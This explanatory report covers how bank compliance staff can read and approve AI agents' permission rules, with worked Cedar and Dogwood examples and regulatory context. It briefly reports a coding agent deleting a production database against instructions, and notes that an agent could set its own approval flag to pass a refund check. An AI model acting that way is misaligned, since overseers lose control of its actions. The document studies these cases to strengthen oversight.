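# Making an AI agent's permission rules readable for risk and compliance staff

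## What an agent's permission rules are and who has to approve them

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by operating other software, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes text. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads an instruction, fetches any further information it needs, picks an action, looks at the result and picks the next one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents more broadly as systems that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" to pursue complex goals.

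The agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to a piece of software, with its inputs, such as "refund $300 to account A". The software may be a payment system, a customer database or an email account. Many agents find and reach it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent only produces text until it makes a tool call, which can move money or change a record.

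Organizations that deploy agents have a written policy on what the agents may do, which compliance staff keep in ordinary language. An engineer, or a language model working for the engineer, turns the policy into permission rules, which a machine applies to each tool call to allow or block it. Someone in risk or compliance (the approver) then signs off the rules, often without being able to read code. How much the approver can know about the rules, and where turning the policy into code changes its meaning, have become pressing questions, particularly in finance. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sees firms moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and that its main worry is agents that start transactions and move money.

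### Why the check sits outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent rules is to paste the written policy into its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. A prompt can hold any rule that a person can put into words, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The company had relied on those instructions, but a conventional access control would have blocked the deletion whatever the model produced.

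Besides the single case of the deleted database, there is some benchmark evidence. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran agents through the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The agent has the airline's policy as text, but the airline's tools don't always enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any booking that exists, even when the policy forbids it. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message, so an operator reading the transcript would have thought the task had been done correctly.

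The researchers then put four short programs, which they call gates, between the agent and the tools. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database and blocks the call if it breaks one particular rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of runs, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test had few runs and was not repeated. Newer models now outperform both, so these percentages are a poor guide to the agents a bank would deploy today. The gain also depends on the tools, and the gates added little in a retail setting where the tools themselves reject forbidden orders.

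In the same experiment, one gate accounted for nearly all the benefit, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another was correct in only 5% of its blocks. Both were deterministic, meaning that the same call in the same circumstances always got the same answer. Moving the check outside the model therefore ensures that the rule will be applied, but not that the rule is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security layer for agents, notes that coded rules are an executable specification of a policy but don't prove that the policy is complete. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that compiles written policies into gates, warns that a layer without judgment of its own will execute defects in the policy "exactly as written".

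Some designs try to keep the judgment by having a second language model check each call against the policy, which adds time and expense to every decision. *NOMOS* tested a rebuilt version of one such system, which lengthened the average simulation by 74% and made 347 extra model calls over 250 airline simulations. A coded gate takes microseconds and makes no model calls. Changing the checking model also made the verdicts worse, so an approval based on the old model can't be assumed to cover the new one.

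A policy engine is the software that does the deterministic kind of checking. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one version, in which the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway and the engine checks each call against the stored permission rules before the tool receives it. The engine logs every decision. Because it runs outside the agent's code, neither a confused model nor a customer who manipulates the model can override its decisions. But the engine can't check calls that bypass the gateway, for example if an engineer has given the agent another route to the payment system.

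An engine of this type returns either "allow" or "block". Other systems add a third result. For example, *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent framework whose permission check can also return "prompt", which pauses the call until a person confirms it.

### Policy as code

Policy-as-code means writing rules in a form that an engine can apply. *Policy as Code (PaC)*, a glossary entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for cloud software, defines it as storing policies in machine-readable files instead of separate documents that people read. The files can be kept in a version-control system, which records who changed which line and lets the organization restore an earlier version.

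Regulated firms usually keep a separate policy document even after the policy is written as code. In CNCF's maturity model, organizations first work out their obligations with compliance teams, then record the policies they have agreed on, and turn them into code only at the third level. By then the policy exists in two versions, maintained by different people.

Four languages come up most often:

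- Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which every rule is either a permit or a forbid.
- Rego is the query language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine that, as Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* explains, makes the decision and leaves other software to carry it out.
- XACML is an XML-based standard for access rules, which the standards body OASIS last corrected in 2017 as *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*.
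- NGAC, which Booth and colleagues list among the standards suited to agents, represents the rules as a graph linking users, objects and their attributes.

Some of these languages are harder for a newcomer than others. Big Bang's *Rego*, a guide for a US Department of Defense software platform, warns that Rego can have a steep learning curve. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) says Cedar's designers wanted a syntax "resembling natural language". AWS's engine also accepts Dogwood, a newer open-source language that has the same permits and forbids as Cedar and adds rules about past actions.

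Vendors now offer all this directly to compliance departments. When AWS released its policy engine for general use in March 2026, it said that security, compliance and operations teams could define the rules without touching the agent's code, and could write them in plain language that converts automatically to Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In ITPro's *Kyndryl wants to help enterprises keep AI agents in line*, a manager at the IT services company Kyndryl described its competing product as putting regulations and operating rules into code that agents "can read and must obey". A buyer would want to know whether a product enforces rules through a policy engine, which works even if the agent never reads them, or relies on the agent reading them, which is the "Pretty Please" approach.

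### How the engine decides

A Cedar rule for an agent has an effect (permit or forbid) and a description of the calls it covers. AWS breaks that description into who is making the request, what operation they want, which gateway the request goes through, and any further conditions, such as a limit on the amount. A rule matches a request if every part of the description fits.

The engine then combines the rules. It allows a request if and only if at least one permit matches it and no forbid matches it. Writing P for the set of permits, F for the set of forbids and r for the request:

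```
allow(r)  ⇔  (∃ p ∈ P : p matches r)  ∧  ¬(∃ f ∈ F : f matches r)
```

The first bracket means that the engine blocks any call that no permit matches (default deny), so an empty rule set blocks everything. The second bracket means that one matching forbid blocks a call, however many permits match it. The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. Disselkoen and colleagues proved these properties for a formal model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then compared the production software with the model on millions of random inputs. An approver can take the combining step as settled, but the content of the rules remains uncertain.

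Suppose a bank has an agent that handles refunds, under two rules. The first permits refunds of at most $2,500. The second forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approved that charge. In Cedar, with the names shortened, an engineer might write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
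when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.input.supervisor_approved };
```

Three requests arrive.

| Request | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, no approval | Yes | No | Allow |
| $800, no approval | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $3,000, supervisor approved | No | No | Deny |

In the third line, a supervisor has approved the $3,000 refund, so the forbid no longer applies, but the engine still blocks the call because no permit covers a refund that large. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that an "unless" clause on a forbid grants no permission. The supervisor's approval therefore only lifts the prohibition, although in ordinary English "not above $500 unless a supervisor approves" suggests that approval is enough. The Cedar documentation calls the $800 refusal an explicit deny, which a supervisor's approval would resolve, and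 the $3,000 refusal an implicit deny, which only a new or wider permit would resolve.

Whether an agent may take an action depends on the whole set of rules, so nobody can judge a rule by reading it alone. For example, AWS suggests an emergency stop for incidents. It is a forbid rule of a few words, with no conditions, and it shuts off every tool no matter how many permit rules the file contains. An approver who receives only the lines that changed since last month can't tell what the agent may do.

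If Cedar cannot evaluate a rule, for instance because an engineer misspelled the name of a data field, it ignores that rule and decides on the rest. A broken permit only blocks legitimate work, but Cedar silently skips a broken forbid, so the permit would let an $800 refund through without approval. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes if someone first runs it against the tool schema, which lists the tools, inputs and outputs that permission rules can refer to.

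### Who signs, and what they can see

Four kinds of people usually take part in the approval, though their titles differ between firms. The business owner runs the refund operation and wants the agent to work. They know what the policy is for, see refund totals and complaints, and sign to confirm that the rules fit the business. The engineer sees the code, the tool schema and the test results, and signs to confirm that the rules run and match their own reading of the policy.

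Risk and compliance staff work from the written policy, often with a summary of the rules and perhaps a demonstration. Their signature matters most because others take it to mean that the coded rules carry out the written policy and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Financial supervisors expect this review to be an "effective challenge", meaning a critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Internal audit later examines the sign-offs, the version history and the engine's logs to establish whether the approval happened and the control worked, but it normally approves nothing itself.

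The records that policy-as-code produces help auditors more than approvers. A version history shows which engineer changed 500 to 5,000 and when, which is what an auditor wants. AWS presents its decision logs as a way for security and compliance teams to audit and validate behaviour. The logs do this only for calls an agent has already made, whereas an approver is signing for future calls. To judge those, the approver would need to know how the rules combine. The Cedar documentation says developers "must understand" how individual results add up to a decision, but nothing comparable exists for the compliance approver, whose signature depends on the same logic.

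In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agents that their regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The regulator's Mills Review of AI in retail finance predicts that people will gradually move from doing tasks to setting boundaries and granting permissions. The law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, lists among the later stages an "approver", who authorises what the AI has prepared, and an "observer", who monitors an AI acting continuously within agreed limits. Signing permission rules belongs with the observer stage, even though the person who signs is called an approver, because one signature sets the limits for every refund that follows. If the approver misreads a rule, the same mistake can be repeated thousands of times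 before anybody checks.

The approver also can't rely on a list of what the agent will do. Security practice recommends least privilege, which means granting only the access a job requires. Booth and colleagues asked the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

### When rules count as legible

Permission rules are legible to an approver who can predict the decision on a new request, spot a rule that departs from the written policy, and name what the rules do not enforce. People often use a weaker standard and call a rule language readable because its keywords are English words. "Permit", "forbid" and "unless" are all plain English, but many readers would still guess the wrong outcome for the $3,000 refund.

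Prediction is the easiest of these to test. A tester shows the approver a request that was not in the training material, asks whether the engine will allow it, and compares the answer with the engine's decision. The engine is deterministic, so every request has a right answer. The choice of requests matters a good deal, because someone who has grasped only "small refunds pass, large ones need approval" will get $300 and $800 right but $3,000 wrong.

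An example in AWS's documentation shows how a rule can depart from its requirement. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule meant to enforce it has the condition `amount < 500`, which would block a refund of exactly $500. The explanation below the code gives the limit as "less than $500", which matches the code but not the requirement. An approver who compared only the code and the explanation would miss the error, because finding it requires checking the original requirement. The difference is harmless here, but the same error in a reporting threshold might not be.

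It is harder to identify what the rules leave out, because a missing rule gives the reader nothing to look at. Some of the written policy was never suitable for an engine. Baracaldo separates strict definitions, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as a ban on flattering the user, which no deterministic mechanism can enforce. Regulations like Europe's data protection law have to be broken into smaller requirements before a machine can enforce any of them. Other omissions are choices or oversights. In the bank's example, each rule applies to a single call, so five refunds of $500 to one customer all pass without a supervisor's approval. The coded forbid rule also checks only that `supervisor_approved` is true, not that the approval was for this charge, as the written rule requires. If the agent sets that value itself, it can pass the check without any approval. *NOMOS*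 guards against this by letting its gates use facts from real tool results and user messages, but never the model's own claims.

No published study seems to have put compliance staff through these tests with an agent's rules.

All three tests rely on a distinction between the policy people intend and the policy the machine enforces. Researchers drew this distinction from interviews with people who manage access rights. The written policy is an intermediate step between the two, and a translation gap is a difference between what it means and what the permission rules enforce. These gaps are easier to notice when the rules block too much, because a customer complains or an employee cannot finish a task, and someone investigates. When the rules allow too much, the refund goes through, much as the forbidden cancellations did in the airline experiment.

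Even a perfect translation doesn't show whether the written policy matches what the bank intended. The bank's engine blocks the $3,000 refund that a supervisor approved. The bank may have wanted a hard ceiling of $2,500, or whoever wrote the policy may have assumed that a supervisor could approve any amount. The policy sentence and the code are the same in both cases, so the approver has to ask the business owner which was intended.

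## What financial supervisors ask of the people who approve

Financial regulators have written for years about who should review a bank's automated systems and what the reviewer needs to know. Their documents show what regulators expect, but not whether the reviews catch mistakes. Regulators wrote most of these documents with credit models or trading programs in mind, long before anyone asked a compliance officer to sign an agent's permission rules. Bank examiners work from them, though, so a compliance department that has to sign such rules will probably start there too.

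### Model risk guidance in the United States

In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a model. The Federal Reserve numbered its version SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017. Many compliance staff know the phrase "effective challenge" from SR 11-7, where it depended on a reviewer's incentives, competence and influence.

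On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on the subject and a 2021 statement about the models banks use in anti-money-laundering work.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use.

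The agencies kept effective challenge in SR 26-2, which says it requires expertise, independence and standing. They recommend it at every stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring.

Much of this challenge takes place during validation, when the bank evaluates whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. Reviewers examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and the tests its developers ran. They also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch, because it may no longer fit as customers and products change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use a model sooner, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about its limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

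The agencies say little about documentation, except that good records keep operations going and help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. They say more about vendors, because a bank that buys a model may never see its code. They still recommend that the bank validate the product, itself or through an outside party, learn how it was designed, monitor its results, and justify any changes to suit the bank. Agents often come from vendors too, and the rules for buying them may change. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a proposal that regulators published in September.

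The Federal Reserve writes that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for managing its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Why the agent and its rules fall outside

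The refund agent described earlier has several parts, and the guidance seems to cover none of them.

SR 26-2 does not cover the agent because its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The agent's permission rules fall outside the definition for a different reason. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes, and the rule that permits refunds of at most $2,500 is one. It compares two numbers and returns yes or no, without estimating anything or applying statistical theory. The policy engine that applies the rule is also deterministic software, so the definition excludes it too.

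An engineer might use a language model to turn the written policy into Cedar. That model never handles a customer's money, but the footnote excludes it too, because it is generative AI.

There are borderline exceptions. If the bank adds a rule that forbids refunds to any customer with a high fraud score, the rule is still a simple comparison, but the guidance does apply to the conventional statistical model that produces the score. If an analyst chose the $500 limit by estimating losses from fraud, a cautious bank could argue that the guidance covers the rule because a statistical theory underlies its design. The guidance would not cover a limit that somebody picked because it was a round number.

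The agencies explain why they left out AI but not why they left out deterministic rules. Presumably they saw little model risk in software that does the same thing every time. But applying an agent's permission rule consistently doesn't help if the rule sets the wrong limit.

Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide which controls it applies to tools, processes and systems that the guidance doesn't cover. So the bank has to decide for itself who reviews the refund rules and how. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own.

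The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the industry for information. The OCC said the request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* later described the request as still planned and reported that regulators were questioning banks about AI without yet being prescriptive. The agencies do not seem to have issued the request by early December 2026, so its questions remain unknown.

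### The British, Canadian and Singaporean texts

Britain has drawn the boundary differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23, defines a model in terms close to the older American definition, but it also covers rules that fall outside the definition. If a deterministic method, such as a set of decision rules, is complex and materially affects business decisions, the regulator asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls. A few hundred refund rules with interacting exceptions might count as complex, though two rules hardly would.

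Canada's banking regulator published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so the language model inside an agent would be covered, though it is less clear whether hand-written permission rules would be. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that directly cover generative AI and agents. In January 2026, another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and to decide where a person must approve an action. It also warns that people who approve an agent's work can come to trust it too easily.

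### What American examiners now look for

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

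The OCC went furthest. On 4 November 2026, it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order of September 2026 gave the name "super intelligence" to what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary agents. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) explains that the April guidance still applies to conventional models and that the new document is meant more for generative and agentic systems. The framework therefore deals with the systems that the footnote left out, though only from the examiner's side. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

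The framework's first topic is purpose, which the OCC describes as the actions that a system or agent may execute. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank might write down before it deploys an agent and again after any material change:

- what the agent is for, and what it is not for
- who or what may start it
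- which data and systems it may use
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

This is close to the written policy that an approver compares with the permission rules, but a bank could complete the whole list without checking that a policy engine enforces any of it.

The OCC also recommends judging risk by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has handed over, not by how advanced the technology is. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under the April definition, by contrast, simple deterministic rules were a reason to leave a system out. An examiner would care more about how much money the refund agent can move than about the two short rules that limit it.

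Under the framework, people can oversee an agent in two ways. According to Morrison Foerster, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it, and "human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Signing a set of permission rules meets neither definition, because the approver doesn't see each refund and may not be watching when it happens. It fits better under governance, where the OCC mentions a complete inventory of systems and the authority to approve them at important points in their life. Morrison Foerster's summary doesn't cover what the person with that authority should understand.

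The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Banks that let a language model draft their permission rules will want to be able to say the same, but readers can't tell from such a statement how carefully the reviewer checked the work.

### What a reviewer who can't read code can supply

Effective challenge is a useful standard to borrow for permission rules, although it isn't formally required for them. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC thinks some model risk principles may be instructive for AI. An approver who can't read code meets part of the effective challenge standard.

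| What effective challenge needs | What it means for the refund rules | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing to gain from putting the agent to work quickly | The compliance approver |
| Standing | Power to hold back the rules until someone fixes them | The compliance approver, if the bank grants a veto |
| Knowledge of the policy | Knowing what the $500 limit is for and which exceptions are legitimate | The compliance approver and the business owner |
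| Knowledge of the rule language | Knowing that "unless" on a forbid rule doesn't permit anything | An engineer who did not write the rules |
| Knowledge of the tools | Knowing which system sets the value `supervisor_approved` | An engineer who runs the refund software |

The Federal Reserve writes of "individuals" with expertise, independence and standing, and doesn't say that one person must have all three. It also says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organizes its departments. A bank could therefore reasonably form a small team in which the compliance officer provides the policy knowledge and has the veto, and a second engineer provides the technical knowledge.

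The arrangement can fail even when everyone does what they were asked. If the engineer who wrote the refund rules is the only person who explains them, the approver is independent but lacks the expertise to check the explanation. Suppose the engineer mistakenly believes that a supervisor's approval is enough for any refund and explains the rules that way. The approver sees that the explanation matches the written policy and signs. The engine then blocks the $3,000 refund that a supervisor approved. An engineer with no stake in the rules would have had a better chance of noticing that they didn't match the explanation.

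A veto is also of little use to an approver who can't identify the problem. To find it, the approver could ask the second engineer about behaviour instead of code, with a request such as "List every way a refund above $500 could go out." The engineer has to answer from the rules and the tool schema. If the answer includes a case where the agent sets `supervisor_approved` itself, the approver can object without reading any Cedar.

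Outcomes analysis also needs some adapting. A bank can check a credit model's predictions against whether borrowers later defaulted, but a permission rule makes no prediction to check. The bank can instead compare the engine's decisions with those the policy requires, for instance in a trial run on past requests. An engineer can set up the run, but the compliance approver is better qualified to say which refunds should have gone through, because that requires knowing the policy.

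Monitoring is similarly divided between compliance staff and engineers. The Federal Reserve lists changes in products, activities and clients as reasons to review a model again. Compliance staff may hear of a new type of refund before the engineers do, while the engineers will know first that a software update has changed the meaning of a data field. Either change can make an approved rule wrong even though its text stays the same, so a bank would need both groups to report to whoever decides on a new review.

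Internal audit shouldn't supply the missing expertise, because the auditors would later be checking their own work. The agencies say auditors judge whether the bank's review practices are rigorous and work as written, and generally don't repeat the validation.

### European rules for trading algorithms

Securities regulators faced much the same problem when trading firms began letting software send orders to exchanges. A trading algorithm acts by itself, moves money quickly, and follows code that most compliance staff can't read. In response, the EU adopted Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which binds investment firms that trade this way. Its opening chapter, *General organisational requirements*, distinguishes what compliance staff must know from what others must know.

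Under Article 2, compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading systems and algorithms operate, and must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge of them. Article 3 requires the firm to employ enough people who understand the systems, their testing and the firm's legal obligations. The EU therefore accepts that compliance officers may not be able to read the code, but requires the firm to give them access to someone who can.

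The articles don't define "a general understanding" or describe a test for it. For the refund agent, it might mean knowing how the engine combines permits and forbids. Someone who knew this could work out what happens to the $3,000 refund, but would probably still miss a rule that used "less than" where the policy meant "at most".

Article 2 should also not be treated as a sufficient standard for approvers because it covers staff who oversee trading. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management, who may or may not work in compliance, authorizes each deployment or substantial update. Article 3 gives risk and compliance staff a fairly narrow authority to challenge. It applies where trading causes disorderly conditions or raises suspicions of market abuse, by which time the algorithm is usually running. A compliance officer who signs an agent's permission rules takes on more than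 this, and a general understanding may not be enough.

The yearly review is closer to a division of labour that banks could copy for agents. Under Article 9, the risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, with help from people who have the necessary technical knowledge. Risk management tells compliance about any deficiencies, internal audit examines the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix the deficiencies identified in the report. No one has to be an expert in everything, but technical staff help write the report rather than only answering questions about it afterwards.

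Between these reviews, Article 11 requires a designated person to review every material change before it goes live, in more depth for larger changes. The firm must also tell traders, compliance and risk management about changes to what the systems do. Article 5 requires the firm to record what changed in the software, when it changed, who changed it and who approved it. The version history of a policy-as-code system already contains most of this, but it doesn't show whether the person who approved a change understood it.

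Several of the regulation's technical controls would also deal with weaknesses in the refund rules:

| Control for trading algorithms | Similar control for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A limit on repeated executions, after which the system stops until a designated person restarts it | A stop after several refunds to one customer, which would catch five separate refunds of $500 |
| A procedure for submitting a blocked order in exceptional cases, with a check by risk management and a named person's authorization | A recorded approval for one particular refund, in place of a value that the agent might set itself |
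| A way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, with compliance in contact with those who can use it | An emergency forbid rule, with a compliance officer who knows whom to call |

The regulation lists the controls that a firm must have, so an approver can ask whether the agent has each one, and find any that are missing, without reading code. No such list exists yet for refund agents, so an approver who reads only the agent's rules has to notice any missing controls themselves.

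### A chief executive's signature and Knight Capital

Under Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, the chief executive of a broker with direct access to the markets must certify each year that the broker's controls and procedures comply with the rule. The controls must be reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders above limits set in advance. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and regularly review whether they work. Few chief executives could check the code themselves, so in practice they depend on a review by others.

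The SEC brought a case under this rule against Knight Capital, an American broker that then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an old function called Power Peg in Knight's order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

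In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate only the new code. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

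When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account for which Knight had set a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced the limit, and the screen staff used to monitor positions didn't display it.

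That limit is a clear example of a translation gap. A reviewer who read only the list of limits would have seen the figure Knight had chosen, but the software didn't apply it. The reused flag is a related danger, since it had different meanings in the old and new code. Something similar could happen to the refund agent if engineers changed what sets `supervisor_approved` without changing the rule that depends on it.

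The SEC found that Knight's review of its controls mostly compiled an inventory of existing controls and made sure they worked as intended. Knight paid too little attention to risks such as a malfunction in the order router. Compliance departments could easily make the same mistake with an agent. If they only confirm that each permission rule does what it should, they will not discover that a rule is missing, or that the agent can reach the payment system without going through the engine.

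The SEC found the chief executive's 2012 certification defective because it did not certify that Knight's controls and procedures complied with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC did not accuse the chief executive of lying or say that an executive should have read the router's code. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

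Better wording probably would not have prevented the loss. The direct cause was a faulty installation a few days before the crash, which a yearly certificate could not have caught. If the signer had been required to vouch for compliance, someone might have asked for evidence, but the case does not prove this. It is also only one case, about software that people wrote and installed by hand.

The SEC's order suggests what an approval form should contain. A form that says "I have reviewed the agent's permission rules" commits the signer to very little and makes it hard to tell later what they checked. A more useful form would name the version of the rules and of the written policy, state who compared them and how, and list the parts of the policy that the rules don't enforce. Knight's eighth server is a reason to also include an engineer's confirmation that the approved version is running everywhere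 the agent operates.

Compliance staff also need to be involved before there is anything to sign. In a footnote, the SEC cites a 2012 case against the New York Stock Exchange, where violations occurred after the compliance department had no role in designing, introducing or running the systems that distributed market data.

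## A bank's written rules and their coded versions, compared line by line

Banks don't normally publish their internal policies, let alone the permission rules they make from them, but in August 2026 AWS published a fictional example of both. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates a tool AWS had released for turning policy documents into permission rules, using six written rules from an imaginary retail bank's compliance document. Each written rule appears next to the code the tool produced from it, so readers can check where the two differ.

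AWS chose these examples to explain its own product, and doesn't report how many other sentences it tried or how many went wrong. The comparison therefore shows what kinds of gap can arise between a written rule and its code, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require testing many sentences.

### Six sentences and six rules

The bank's agent can verify a caller's identity, file a dispute, refund a disputed charge, move money between a customer's own accounts, and ask a supervisor to approve a charge. The compliance team wrote the rules document for human staff. It covers the $2,500 and $500 refund limits mentioned earlier in more detail.

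The coded versions are in Dogwood because Cedar evaluates each request on its own and can't express rules such as "only after an approval" or "at most three an hour". According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood checks the agent's history to see whether a condition on past calls holds, then passes the result to Cedar, which evaluates the request as usual.

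The authoring tool takes the written document and the tool schema and works in four steps:

1. **Split.** It breaks the document into single rules, each about a particular tool or group of tools.
2. **Sort.** It separates the rules that a policy engine can enforce from those it can't, and sets the second group aside.
3. **Translate.** It writes Dogwood code for the remaining rules, using the names in the tool schema.
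4. **Validate.** A compiler checks that the code is grammatical and that every name in it exists in the schema. If the compiler rejects a rule, the tool tries again with the error messages, up to a fixed number of times.

Only the last step involves no judgment. The compiler would reject the misspelling `ammount`, but it would accept a limit of 25,000 where the policy has 2,500, because both are valid numbers. AWS tells users to compare each rule with its sentence in the policy, and says the document's owner must decide whether they match. At a bank, the owner is probably someone in compliance, who may not be able to read Dogwood.

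The table gives a shortened version of each sentence, the telling parts of its code, and a plain reading of the code.

| Written rule | Parts of the coded rule | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500 | `permit` … `amount <= 2500` | Allow a refund of at most 2500 during those hours |
| No transfer unless the caller passed an identity check for the same account in the previous 15 minutes | `permit` … `formerly within 15m` … `verified: true` | Allow a transfer if a successful check of the same account finished in the past 15 minutes |
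| Block a transfer if the 12-hour total would exceed $50,000 | `forbid` … `sum` … `total > 50000` | Block a transfer if it and the earlier ones add up to more than 50000 |
| At most three refund attempts per account in an hour | `forbid` … `count` … `n > 3` | Block the fourth and later attempts on the same account within an hour |
| Reject a dispute if its description contains a Social Security number | `forbid` … `decimal("0.2")` | Block the filing if a detector's confidence that it contains such a number is 0.2 or more |
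| A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge in the last 30 minutes | `forbid` … `amount > 500` … `unless` … `approved: true` | Block a refund above 500 unless a supervisor approved the same charge in the past 30 minutes |

Some of the notation is easy to misread. Inside a condition about the past, `input.account` means the account in the earlier call, while `context.input.account` means the account in the call the engine is deciding now. The identity rule enforces the words "the same account" by requiring the two to be equal. Without that comparison, the rule would look much the same to a newcomer, but a check of any account would unlock transfers from every other account.

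The approval rule doesn't share the weakness of `supervisor_approved`, because the engine searches its own record for a result from the approval tool. But the request to the supervisor contains only the charge number, so the approval isn't tied to an amount. The approval can also be reused within 30 minutes, so the agent could make two $2,000 refunds on one charge unless the refund software rejects the second. The written rule allows this too, so the code matches it, but the compliance team may not have thought of the case.

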